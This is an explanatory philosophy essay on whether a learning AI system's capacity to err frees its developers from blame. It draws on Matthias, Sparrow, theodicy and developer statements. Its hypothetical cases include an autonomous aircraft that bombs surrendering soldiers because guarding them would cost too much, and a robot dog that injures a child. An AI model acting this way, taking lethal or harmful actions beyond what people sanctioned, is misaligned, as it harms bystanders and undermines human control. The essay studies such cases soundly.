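# Does giving an AI system learning autonomy shift moral responsibility away from its developers?

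## What is the argument that a learning system must be allowed to make mistakes?

A learning system is a computer program that gets part of its behaviour from data and experience, rather than all of it from instructions a person wrote. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) is of this kind, including chatbots, software that recommends films, and models that estimate when a factory machine will break down. Such systems sometimes do harm that nobody intended. One argument is that their makers are not to blame for this, or not fully, because a system that learns has to be free to make mistakes, and its makers cannot know beforehand what those mistakes will be. Theologians have long defended God in much the same way, arguing that creatures with freedom and room to grow will sometimes do evil, and that God is not at fault when they do.

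A system's developers are the people and organisation that design, train and release it, as distinct from the deployers or users who put it to work. Learning autonomy is a system's ability to form or change its own behaviour from data and experience, in training or after release, without a person specifying each change. This sense of "autonomy" is weaker than the one used in ethics, so even a spam filter, which has no will, has some learning autonomy.

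### How a learning system differs from a programmed one

An early program for playing checkers (draughts) makes the difference easy to see. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote it, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), explained how such a machine works. At each turn the machine gives every legal move a score and plays the move with the highest one. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum:

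score = a × command of the board + b × mobility + c × number of pieces

If the programmer fixes the weights a, b and c permanently, the machine has a rigid style, and an opponent who finds its weak point can keep exploiting it. A learning version records its games and, after each game or batch of games, shifts the weights towards those that went with winning, say from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. Samuel wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights, but the new values depended on the results of the games and nobody chose them directly. After a day or so of play, the machine could beat Samuel rather consistently, until he studied and practised more.

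Alan Turing (1950) had asked how a machine's rules can change if its program already fixes what it will do in every case. His answer was that only minor, temporary rules change, and a permanent set of rules governs how they do. This matters for responsibility because the permanent rules are the developer's work, even when the temporary ones are not. The same division exists in a modern language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), though it has billions of weights where Samuel's program had a handful.

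### Three places where a system can learn

Most learning happens in training, before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process for a language model, in which developers train it, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The model makes an enormous number of errors in training, but they happen on the developer's own computers and usually harm no one outside.

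A system can also learn by exploring in its working environment, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. For example, a warehouse robot might try an unfamiliar grip on a parcel. If the grip fails, the robot breaks someone's parcel.

A system can also change after release through continual learning, which updates its weights as it works, or through memory, which leaves the weights fixed and lets the system consult notes from earlier sessions. According to the Oxford piece, the difference matters in practice because a developer can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

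Today's language models learn mainly in training, partly because of cost. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), developers deploy most language-model agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) with their weights frozen because repeated updates are expensive and complex. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, found no laboratory that had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. But some products already change after release. Wilf-Townsend reports that the coding company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, and that several laboratories offer memory features. Another method, low-rank adaptation, adds a thin layer of trainable weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likens it to a sticky note in a cookbook.

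The need to keep learning can be stronger outside chatbots. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Each new configuration brings new data. A model frozen in the first year would have had no data on the later products, but a model that learns from new data tends to forget the old. Methods designed to learn without forgetting cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

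*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) is the clearest recent example of an agent learning from its own failures. The researchers, who work for a company that makes memory systems for agents, gave agents 97 tasks in a simulated bank and had each agent try every task four times. In each task, the agent talked with a customer played by another model and had to work out the bank's rules from about 700 policy documents. In one condition, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, and then wrote itself a short rule that it could look up on later attempts. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When the agent was also given the correct solution after each failure, the figure rose to 2.6 times, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved.

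No human reviewed the rules, so the agents had full learning autonomy, but the researchers had still decided much about what an agent could learn. An agent that knew only that it had failed could record what to avoid but not a guess at the right action. To stop confident mistakes from spreading, the researchers also kept anything an agent tried to save mid-conversation out of the memory. The customers were simulated, whereas in a real bank the first failure would have involved somebody's account.

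### The argument in steps

Put as strongly as its premises allow, the argument for the developer goes like this:

1. Some useful tasks are too varied or too poorly understood for anyone to write down the rules, so a system that does them must learn.
2. Learning requires error.
3. The errors come from the system's own experience, and no instruction from the developer contains them.
4. Developers cannot predict or control these errors.
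5. Nobody is to blame for what they cannot predict or control.
6. So developers are not to blame for the errors of a system that learns.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion and also think that a machine cannot be at fault. They say that such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which blame for a harm seems warranted but nobody meets the conditions for bearing it.

The premise people grant most readily is that learning requires error. Turing observed that learnt processes never give complete certainty of result, since if they did, they could not be unlearnt. That is a good reason to expect some error from any learner, but it doesn't show that the errors have to affect the public. A model that fails a million times in training already satisfies the premise. Whether it must also fail with a patient or a pedestrian depends on what training can teach.

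The claim that developers cannot predict or control the errors also depends on where the learning happens. It is weakest for a frozen model, because the developer can test the same model that people will use. It is strongest for a system that keeps changing after the developer hands it over. In a hypothetical case from Wilf-Townsend, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model, and a software company then retrains the model for the insurance trade. An insurance agent uses it for some time and unintentionally turns it into a model that discriminates against clients. The agent, who caused the change, understood the system least, while the developer, who understood it best, no longer had control over it. Wilf-Townsend treats this as a problem that may arise with continual learning.

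### Blame, and three ways to answer it

The argument tends to mix several senses of "responsibility". Suppose a parent lends the family car to a seventeen-year-old with a new licence, who misjudges a turn and knocks down a cyclist. The parent owes the cyclist an explanation of how the teenager came to be driving. This is answerability, and it can exist even if the parent did nothing wrong. The parent may also have to pay for the bicycle and the broken wrist. This is liability, a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, and it can also exist without blame. Blameworthiness, which is what "moral responsibility" usually means in this debate, concerns whether the parent is a fitting target of blame. Responsibility can also be forward-looking, as in the parent's duty before the accident to keep the brakes in order.

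Philosophers commonly set two conditions on blameworthiness. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over the outcome for blame to be fair. A teenage driver's parent was not driving but did control access to the keys. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the act could lead to. Because this includes what the person should have known, a parent who has never sat beside the teenager on a busy road cannot plead ignorance of how the teenager drives there.

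Someone facing blame can justify the act, excuse it, or transfer it to someone else. Suppose a person is blamed for letting a teenager drive. They could justify the decision by arguing that it was right on balance, because young people have to learn to drive, they can only finish learning on real roads, and the small risk is worth it. They could excuse it by conceding that it was wrong but arguing that they could not help it or could not have known the danger, for example because the teenager had hidden a history of blackouts. Or they could argue that the act belongs to the teenager, who was driving and should therefore take the blame.

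Each reply fails under different facts. The justification is doubtful if the teenager could have learned the same lesson in an empty car park. The excuse fails if the parent had seen the teenager texting at the wheel the week before. The transfer requires someone else who can bear blame, so a parent who hands the keys to a six-year-old can't shift the blame to the child. Even when the other party can bear blame, this need not reduce the first person's share. The teenager can be wholly at fault for the turn, and the parent can still be at fault for lending the car.

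Under these distinctions, the argument for the developer combines three defences. The claim that useful systems must learn, and learn by error, is the start of a justification. The claim that the errors come from the system's own experience suggests a transfer of responsibility. The claim that nobody could have foreseen the errors is an excuse. The justification and the excuse are hard to combine, because a developer who offers the justification has weighed the errors in advance and accepted them. The developer can reply that they knew there would be errors but not which ones. One of the main disputes between defenders of the argument and its critics is whether that much ignorance is enough for an excuse.

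### What developers say

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of steadily more capable systems and learning from how people use each one. The company writes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" and that it does "not assume we can predict all future challenges in AI alignment" from theory alone. (Alignment is the work of making a system's behaviour match human values and intentions.) This comes close to the premise about prediction, but OpenAI draws a different conclusion from it, one that justifies release with conditions attached. Because theory will not reveal every problem, the company says, it must test before and after release, stack several safeguards, and hold back or restrict a model whose risks outweigh its benefits.

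In this passage, OpenAI and society at large are also the ones supposed to learn from deployment, while the model may stay frozen throughout. So the case for iterative deployment doesn't rest on a machine's need to make mistakes, although the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI does call safety a "shared responsibility" of industry, academia, government and the public. In context, this is forward-looking responsibility for a job that no single organisation can do. It would be unfair to read it as a claim that everybody is to blame for a particular harm.

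In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants and that it uses in training. In the post introducing it, Anthropic says it moved away from a list of standalone principles because a model must be able to generalise in order to exercise judgment in new situations, and specific rules can go wrong in unanticipated cases. This is close to the claim that useful systems must learn. However, the company is referring to its own mistakes, not the model's, when it writes that "we expect to make mistakes (and hopefully correct them) along the way".

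In the post, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may depart from the constitution and promises to be open about where it does. It also says it ranks human oversight above everything else because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, and people must still be able to correct or stop them. A company that takes this position will find it harder to excuse its model's errors, because it has publicly said that errors will come and has undertaken to keep the ability to control the model.

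The constitution does contain something closer to a transfer of responsibility, but to humans. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, quotes its provision that operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, "take on responsibility for ensuring Claude is used appropriately within their platform" by accepting Anthropic's usage policies. This is an ordinary division of labour between a supplier and a business customer, and it assigns no responsibility to the model. Frazier also quotes Anthropic's description of its whole enterprise as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Even if one thinks the bet is bad, it is still a justification, because a person who calculates a bet has accepted that it may go wrong.

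Tablan and colleagues, who develop a memory product, go furthest in treating failure as useful. They say that every episode an agent runs is a chance to learn, and that today's agents waste nearly all of these chances. But they too claim only that learning from mistakes is useful. None of these companies writes that a mistake is the system's responsibility and therefore not its maker's. Developers seldom make that claim outright, and those who openly defend it are mostly philosophers.

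### The same argument about God

The problem of evil is the question of how a good, all-knowing and all-powerful God could allow evil. A theodicy gives reasons that would justify God in allowing it. Some theodicies appeal to the value of free will, which creatures can misuse. Others, most notably the philosopher John Hick's, appeal to the mature character that people develop through hardship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* requires that the good outweigh the suffering and that the suffering be logically necessary for the good. For example, if neighbours grow closer by rebuilding after a tornado, but a block party would have brought them just as close, their closeness does not justify the tornado.

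A developer's defence of a learning machine has the same form as the free will defence of God. In both cases the maker could have made something tamer, or nothing, but made a thing that acts for itself and does harm. The maker argues that freedom, or the capacity to learn, is worth having, that nobody can have it without the risk of wrong, and that the wrong was the creature's own doing. The test of the tornado and the block party also applies to developers, but it has to be more practical, because they are limited by money, time and known technique, while an all-powerful God is limited only by what is logically possible. For a developer, the test is whether a simulator, a smaller trial or a slower release would have taught the system the same thing.

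The two cases differ most in whether the creator can plead ignorance. An all-knowing God cannot, so a theodicy has to rely on justifying what God allows and transferring blame to humans. Developers are ignorant of much that their systems will do, so they can use this defence. But while nearly everyone thinks humans can bear blame, it is far from clear that a language model can.

The comparison goes back to Turing, who proposed writing a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult mind. The education would rely partly on rewards that make the preceding behaviour more likely to recur and punishments that make it less likely. He warned that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to some extent to predict what it does. He also didn't expect the first child machine to be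 a good one, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing's teacher is therefore less helpless than the developer in step 4, with some power to predict the pupil and full power to replace it.

Wiener thought that an inventor who builds a game-playing machine takes on the role of "a limited creator". He compared Samuel's contest with his checkers program to the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, where God plays against a being that God made. He accepted that the designer had, in one sense, built in all of the machine's intelligence, but said the designer need not have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he would have had no trouble winning.

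Wiener still did not excuse the designer. He suspected that people were drawn to automatic machines partly because they wished to place responsibility for a dreadful decision elsewhere, for instance on "a mechanical device which one cannot fully understand". He asked more of designers as automation spread, because the penalties for errors of foresight would grow. In building a machine that seeks goals, he wrote, "we must foresee all steps of the process for which it is designed". This is hard to reconcile with his own account of Samuel's machine, whose habits its designer had not foreseen. Perhaps the best way to reconcile them is through a remark he made about cars. He wrote that he would very much hate to ride on the first trial of an automobile steered by photoelectric feedback unless it had a handle by which he could take over when he saw it heading for a tree.

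## If no one could predict what the system learned, is no one responsible?

The best-known argument that makers escape blame concerns machines that lack the kind of handle Wiener wanted in a self-steering car. Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can predict what it will do, so nobody has enough control over it to deserve blame for the harm it causes.

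### From the operating manual to the robot pet

On Matthias's account, as on most, responsibility requires knowledge and control. With an ordinary device, the operating manual gives the operator both, because it specifies how the device will react to what the operator does. The operator is responsible for the results as long as the device behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual can be unwritten. Everyone knows how candles work, so people who burn down their own houses while using a candle properly are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

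This handover fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold, because no manual can list behaviour the machine has yet to learn. Matthias imagines an elevator system in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since installation, so the company could neither predict nor prevent the delay. Matthias accepts this reply and concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible "for this specific behaviour of the machine". In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point".

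Matthias argues that the manufacturer can't just finish the training first and sell an elevator that no longer changes, because the way the building is used changes. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle elevators should learn to wait there, and when it ends they should stop doing so. The system can only manage this through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and adjusts itself according to the results. It will make errors along the way, even if someone can prove mathematically that it will eventually settle on the best behaviour. Matthias writes that its creator therefore cannot try to eliminate errors, but "must explicitly permit them".

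Matthias's most troubling example is based on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. Suppose an advanced version can alter its own gait and discovers that galloping makes its battery last longer. It gallops around the apartment, runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody. His general conclusion suggests that nobody is, because no one had enough control over what the robot did.

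Matthias attributes these cases to a change in programming. A traditional programmer writes every statement, can inspect and correct any of them, and is rightly responsible for all the errors. The designer of a neural network (a program that stores what it has learned as numerical weights) chooses its structure but can't tell from the weights what it has learned. When a system uses reinforcement learning in its working environment, even testing is incomplete, because the system changes after the test. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the program itself. Matthias says the programmer's role gradually changes "from coder to creator of software organisms". In a later book chapter, he added that a machine's extra senses, speed and perfect memory prevent humans from supervising it in real time, and he proposed criteria for holding such machines responsible in a purely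 legal sense.

The argument also needs the premise that we "cannot do without such systems". Matthias thinks that traffic control, planetary exploration and automated medical diagnosis are too complex for fixed programs, and that most people would not accept leaving such tasks undone. Society could avoid the gap by giving up learning machines, but he does not consider this realistic.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

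For weapons, Sparrow (2007) makes the opposite choice in *Killer Robots* and would give up the machines. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but none that could justify the killing. If a human had done it, there would be a war crimes trial.

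Sparrow argues that nobody can be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon that learns. Unless the programmers were negligent, they are not responsible, because they may have warned the buyer of the risk and because the system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander is not responsible either, because they ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The machine cannot be held responsible because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, which is the least we owe to the enemy and to grieving relatives. He therefore concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

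But Sparrow doesn't think unpredictability is enough to clear the commander of responsibility. He compares using a weapon that is autonomous only in the sense that people can't always predict what it will do to firing long-range artillery. The officer who orders the fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow would clear the commander only if the machine really chose its own targets, in a sense he admits is "somewhat mysterious". Matthias's elevator is unpredictable, but nothing in Matthias's description suggests that it chooses in any richer sense, so by Sparrow's standard it is closer to artillery than to the aircraft.

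Sparrow compares his robots to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to bear blame. He writes that nobody is responsible when child armies kill civilians. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), uses the same example to support the opposite conclusion, that most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible. This seems the better reading, because one reason it is wrong to give the child a gun is that the officer can't control what the child does with it.

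### Four gaps, and which of them learning threatens

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, which have different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What learning contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A fitting target for blame | An avoidable crash that no individual could predict or prevent | A great deal, by making behaviour harder to predict and control |
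| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's actions to others | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | A great deal, because even designers can't fully read what a network has learned |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A contractor that can't or won't disclose why a welfare system failed | Something, but outsourcing and secrecy also hide the reasons |
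| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duties, and the ability and will to meet them | A manager who thinks that protecting users' privacy is someone else's job | Little directly |

Culpability here means blameworthiness, and both kinds of accountability are forms of answerability. So learning mainly makes it harder to blame people or to get an explanation from them. An older difficulty, the problem of many hands, adds to this when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to blame any of them. An automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, a regulator, and data from thousands of other drivers. A crash could therefore leave a culpability gap even if the car had stopped learning years before.

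Active responsibility is different, because a developer's duties don't shrink when a system learns. If anything, there is more to check. But the gaps affect one another, since people who can count on escaping blame have less incentive to work for safety, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out. So if developers came to believe Matthias's argument, they might take less care, leading to harms they could have prevented.

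### Control over the risk

Several replies to Matthias start from the decision to put the machine to work. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich asks what a commander who uses an autonomous weapon controls. On his strict definition, a person controls an outcome if they could give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur if they didn't give it. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander doesn't control whether it bombs one particular truck, because in similar circumstances the same order might have led it to another target or to none. But there would have been no bombing without the order, so the commander does control whether people in the region face the risk.

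In Himmelreich's clearest example, a killer has two victims and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer starts the machine, and it kills the first victim. The killer had no control over which of them would die, but that does not excuse the killing.

The example shows that a person can be responsible without controlling the particular outcome. It doesn't show that developers are to blame for what their systems do, since the killer wanted a death and was certain to get one. Himmelreich therefore adds a case with good intentions. The head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger, and the climber and a ranger die. The head of the service has to answer for the decision but may not be blameworthy, depending on the evidence and on whether the risk was reasonable. Most developers are more like the head of the rescue service than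 the killer.

The outcome that Himmelreich's commander controls is also very broad: the weapon flies and then bombs some target or none. That covers everything that could happen after takeoff, so controlling this outcome just means controlling whether the weapon takes off. This may be all the argument needs, provided that the commander also knows roughly what the risk is. A developer usually controls much more, such as what the system may try, how fast it may move, and when it stops learning.

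Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing an act might go wrong does not make someone responsible when it does. People who go on holiday know that they might be mugged, but they aren't responsible for the mugging. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van is a better example, because the tourists put only themselves at risk and there is a mugger to blame. Every driver knows that such accidents happen, but we don't blame this one. The paper is right that awareness of a risk is not enough for blame. But awareness does make taking the risk a decision that can be good or bad, depending on how large the risk was, what it was for and what precautions the person took.

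The optimists also ask the pessimists to prove more. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Königs argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that it is unclear whether and when such gaps occur, and why they would matter morally if they did. Control over release is one reason to share the first doubt. If somebody is to blame for releasing a dangerous system, there is much less of a gap than Matthias supposed, even if nobody chose the system's last movement.

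### Whether existing practices are enough

Tigard, another critic of the gap, argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are already varied and flexible enough to deal with learning machines. Part of his case, according to Gogoshin's *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), is that machines themselves can be responsible in some of these ways. The more modest claim that existing practices can deal with the humans involved does not depend on machines being responsible.

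*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers the best support for holding people responsible for harm they could not specifically predict. It describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, and nobody could have predicted when it would happen. But the driver knew about the condition, could weigh the danger against the wish to drive, and chose to drive. We already hold people responsible in such cases, so losing control after a decision does not cancel responsibility for the decision. The chapter applies this reasoning to the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car. Neither can predict a particular accident, but the kinds of accident that can happen are limited and fairly obvious.

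The chapter presents users as the most obvious culprits, but its reasoning applies at least as well to developers, who typically know more than users about how the system works. It also says that AI developers must think even harder than other designers about bad effects because they often can't predict exactly what their systems will decide, whereas Matthias treats the same unpredictability as a reason not to hold developers responsible.

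Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, draw a more relaxed lesson from existing practice. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and we accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would treat learning machines the same way, as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we already know what counts as reasonable care. Engineers broadly agree on that for bridges, but it is still in dispute for systems with emergent behaviour. This criticism is fair. Existing practices show that developers can be to blame for taking a risk with a machine they can't fully predict, but they don't yet establish how much care is enough.

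### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Other philosophers accept that there is a gap and propose that people fill it by taking responsibility. Kiener, in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by performing a speech act, roughly as one makes a promise by saying "I promise". As Gogoshin describes the proposal, they would take on answerability. They would owe the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology, would follow up on how the victims were doing, and would take precautions against a repetition. Only people involved in developing or using the system could do this. Goetze argues that computer professionals are morally obliged to take responsibility for what their systems do, even when they are not initially responsible for it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility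 gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check" in advance, accepting responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

If the makers of the galloping robot dog visited the injured child's family, explained what had happened and changed the software, that would be worth a lot whether or not they were at fault, but it would not settle whether they were. These proposals make someone answerable for the harm but do not refute Matthias's conclusion about blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also object to the blank check because blaming a general who did nothing wrong, merely because of an earlier promise, looks to them like scapegoating.

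It is also unclear who should take responsibility. Kiener and Goetze both look to people connected with the system, and surely they are right, since an apology from a stranger would not help the family. But the developers are specially connected to the injury because they built and sold the robot, and we can ask whether they should have done so.

### Responsibility before freedom

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke try to settle responsibility before anything goes wrong. In their view, a right to act freely in society comes with a duty to respect the same right in others, and those who can't be held to that duty, such as small children and machines, don't have the right. When an autonomous machine acts in public without interference, it does so under its user's right, so the user has to answer for what it does. A responsibility gap appears only if we forget that the machine had no such right of its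 own.

They compare the user to a manager who gives a data analyst access to sensitive files. If the analyst accidentally leaks them, the manager is responsible for granting the access. They also compare the user to someone who helps an old man load furniture into his car and later learns that the furniture was stolen. The helper meant no harm and wasn't reckless, but is still responsible in a restricted sense for making the theft possible.

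The furniture example does not fully support the attractive idea that whoever lets a machine loose has already accepted responsibility for it. Most of us would expect the helper to assist in getting the furniture back, but would think it harsh to blame them. The helper is answerable for the loss and perhaps owes compensation.

Holding the user responsible is also odd. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke hold the maker responsible only for recklessness or negligence in design and manufacture. Once the robot dog's maker had met that standard and given the buyers adequate information, responsibility would fall on the parents. Yet the parents only switched the robot on, while the maker had decided to let it change its own gait in people's homes. If granting a machine freedom brings responsibility, then developers should bear some for granting it the freedom to learn.

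### Would it be better to stop blaming?

Gogoshin thinks most participants in this debate are trying to preserve a practice of blame that may not be worth preserving. She accepts that AI produces responsibility gaps, but denies that they make matters much worse, because blame already works badly among humans. It can make people defensive and teach them to avoid censure instead of caring about the harm they do. It also falls hardest on people with few means of making amends.

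Gogoshin's main example is Toyota, which she takes from the philosopher Bruce Waller. According to Waller, managers in the company's early years punished workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid them, and cars left the factory with multiple defects. The company later began to treat errors as information about the whole process and to value workers who reported them, and quality rose sharply. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change. Gogoshin would like AI to be handled in a similar way, with the people affected taking control at the start. They would need to know a system's error rate and consent to its use, and the system would have to serve the public interest.

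This argument has considerable merit, especially inside a company, where an engineer who fears blame for a strange test result may not report it. But the Toyota example concerns workers and managers who shared an interest in building better cars. The child whom the robot dog injures is outside the company, and the company may find it cheaper to leave the robot as it is. Gogoshin's proposal also gives developers no special protection. If blame is a bad practice, it is bad for everyone, including the careless driver and the corrupt official, whether or not a machine learned anything. Her conditions on release would demand more of many developers than they face now.

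### The step that fails

Another of Matthias's examples shows where his argument goes wrong. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it raises more false alarms, which frighten patients and cost them money. Matthias says that the programmer did the best anyone could and so can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms. That seems right, but the programmer still decided what kind of error patients would suffer, despite being unable to predict any single error. If the programmer had chosen to let tumours through to spare healthy people the worry, the families of patients who died could have blamed the programmer for that choice.

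So it doesn't follow that a developer who could not predict a particular act could not be blamed for permitting acts of that kind. Matthias says that the creator must explicitly permit errors, and the creator has control over whether to permit them. He sets aside statistical knowledge of a machine's errors because it is no guarantee against them, but a person can be to blame for taking a risk without any guarantee of how it will turn out. The issue he calls "a different point" in the footnote about selling elevators is the main question about the manufacturer's responsibility.

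His remaining defence is that there may have been no safer system to sell, and that society needs these machines. This is a justification for permitting the errors, no longer an excuse based on the developer's ignorance, and it has to be established separately for each machine. It works quite well for the elevator, since a building full of people gets shorter waits and the likely harm is a missed meeting. The case for the robot dog is weak because nobody needs a toy that can learn to run fast around small children, and the manufacturer could have limited its speed while still letting it learn to cross a carpet.

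The argument still has some force when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that there may be a real gap in responsibility in such cases. The chapter adds that this need not be a moral disaster, since engineers can often repair the system to prevent a repetition, and a community can honour the dead without punishing anyone. But to use this excuse, a developer has to show that the kind of harm was unforeseeable, not just that they couldn't predict when and where it would happen.

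## Does giving a creature free will clear its maker of blame?

A developer who cannot plead ignorance can still say that the system is to blame. Christian thinkers made a similar argument in the free will defence, which shifts blame for wrongdoing from God to the creatures he gave free will.

### A good gift, badly used

The theologian Augustine discussed an early version of this question in his dialogue *De libero arbitrio*. His companion Evodius asks why God gave people free choice, since without it they could not sin. Augustine answers that without it they could not do right either, because a good deed, like a sin, has to be willed. He argues that God gave free will only for doing right, since it would be unjust to punish people for sinning if God had also given it for that purpose.

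Evodius then asks why God didn't give people a will that, like justice, they could not misuse. Augustine replies by ranking good things. Virtues such as justice and prudence rank highest, and nobody can misuse them. Bodily goods rank lowest, since people can live rightly without them. Free will comes in between, because nobody can live rightly without it but anyone can misuse it. People also do cruel things with their hands, yet we think a body without hands lacks something good. Augustine concludes that we should condemn those who misuse free will rather than God for giving it.

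Developers can't use part of this argument. Augustine tells Evodius that if God certainly gave free will, then God was right to give it, and in exactly that form, because nobody can justly blame God. When the giver is human, we have to consider what was given and to whom. A penknife and a loaded gun both have good uses, but we would judge a parent who gave a ten-year-old a penknife very differently from one who gave a ten-year-old a loaded gun.

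Earlier in the dialogue *On the Free Choice of the Will*, Augustine says that evil people cause their own evildoing. Evodius wonders whether people sin only because they have learned how, and if so, who taught them. For a learning system, the question of who taught it often has an answer, because the system learned from data and rewards that its developer chose.

### The beings God could have made

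The best-known attack on the free will defence is Mackie's *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955). Mackie argued that it is contradictory to believe in both evil and an all-powerful, wholly good God, if a good being always eliminates evil as far as it can and nothing limits an all-powerful one. He thought free will was perhaps the most important proposed solution, but he replied that people sometimes freely choose the good, and if it is possible for someone to do so once, it is possible for them to do so every time. He concluded that God could have made free beings who always choose the good, and so did not have to choose between innocent automata and free beings who sometimes go wrong.

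A believer might reply that freedom requires some wrong choices. Mackie thought this would turn freedom into randomness. If people's choices come from their characters, then God, who made their characters, is responsible for the choices. God avoids responsibility only if the choices come from nothing in the person, and it is hard to see why such choices would be valuable. Mackie objected that the defence switches between two senses of "freedom", one that makes it worth having and another that clears God of responsibility.

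Antony Flew made a similar objection in the same year, starting from the ordinary meaning of "free". In passages Plantinga quotes in *The Free Will Defence* (1965), Flew says that a person could have avoided an action if they would have been able to act differently had they chosen to. This can be true even if their choice had causes and somebody predicted it. This view, that an action can be both free and causally determined, is called compatibilism. If it is correct, God could have arranged the laws of nature so that everyone always freely chose to do right.

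Mackie also asked why God doesn't leave people free when they will rightly and step in when they begin to will wrongly. He thought the only possible explanation was that the value of freedom in a wrong act outweighs the act's wrongness, which conflicts with how believers usually talk about sin.

### Plantinga's answer

Plantinga replied to Flew that God cannot cause people to do right and also leave them free. He thought Flew was misusing the word "free", but he was willing to accept that usage and talk about "unfettered" actions instead, meaning free actions that no earlier causes determine. He then claimed that a world where people do both good and evil unfettered acts is better than one where they do only good, fettered ones.

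He replied to Mackie that saying God creates free people "such that they always do what is right" is ambiguous. It may mean that God causes them to do right, in which case they aren't free. Or it may mean that God creates free people who, as it turns out, always do right, which is possible, but whether it happens is up to them.

Plantinga later developed this answer with the idea of transworld depravity, which Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne (1998) set out in *Transworld sanctity and Plantinga's Free Will Defense*. For any possible person, there are possible histories in which that person is free and never does wrong. The person suffers from transworld depravity if each of these histories includes a situation in which they would do wrong if God set up exactly that situation and left them free. God therefore can't bring about any of these blameless histories by creating this person.

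*A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* describes Plantinga's example of Curley Smith, a mayor who takes $35,000 to stop opposing a bill and would surely have taken $36,000 as well. There is a possible history in which somebody offers Smith $36,000 and he freely refuses. But God can't produce that history by arranging the offer and leaving Smith free, because Smith would take the money. God could keep bribes away from him, but if Smith suffers from transworld depravity, he would then do wrong in some other way, perhaps by breaking a promise to a friend. If every possible person has this depravity, God can't create free people who do good without also creating some who do evil.

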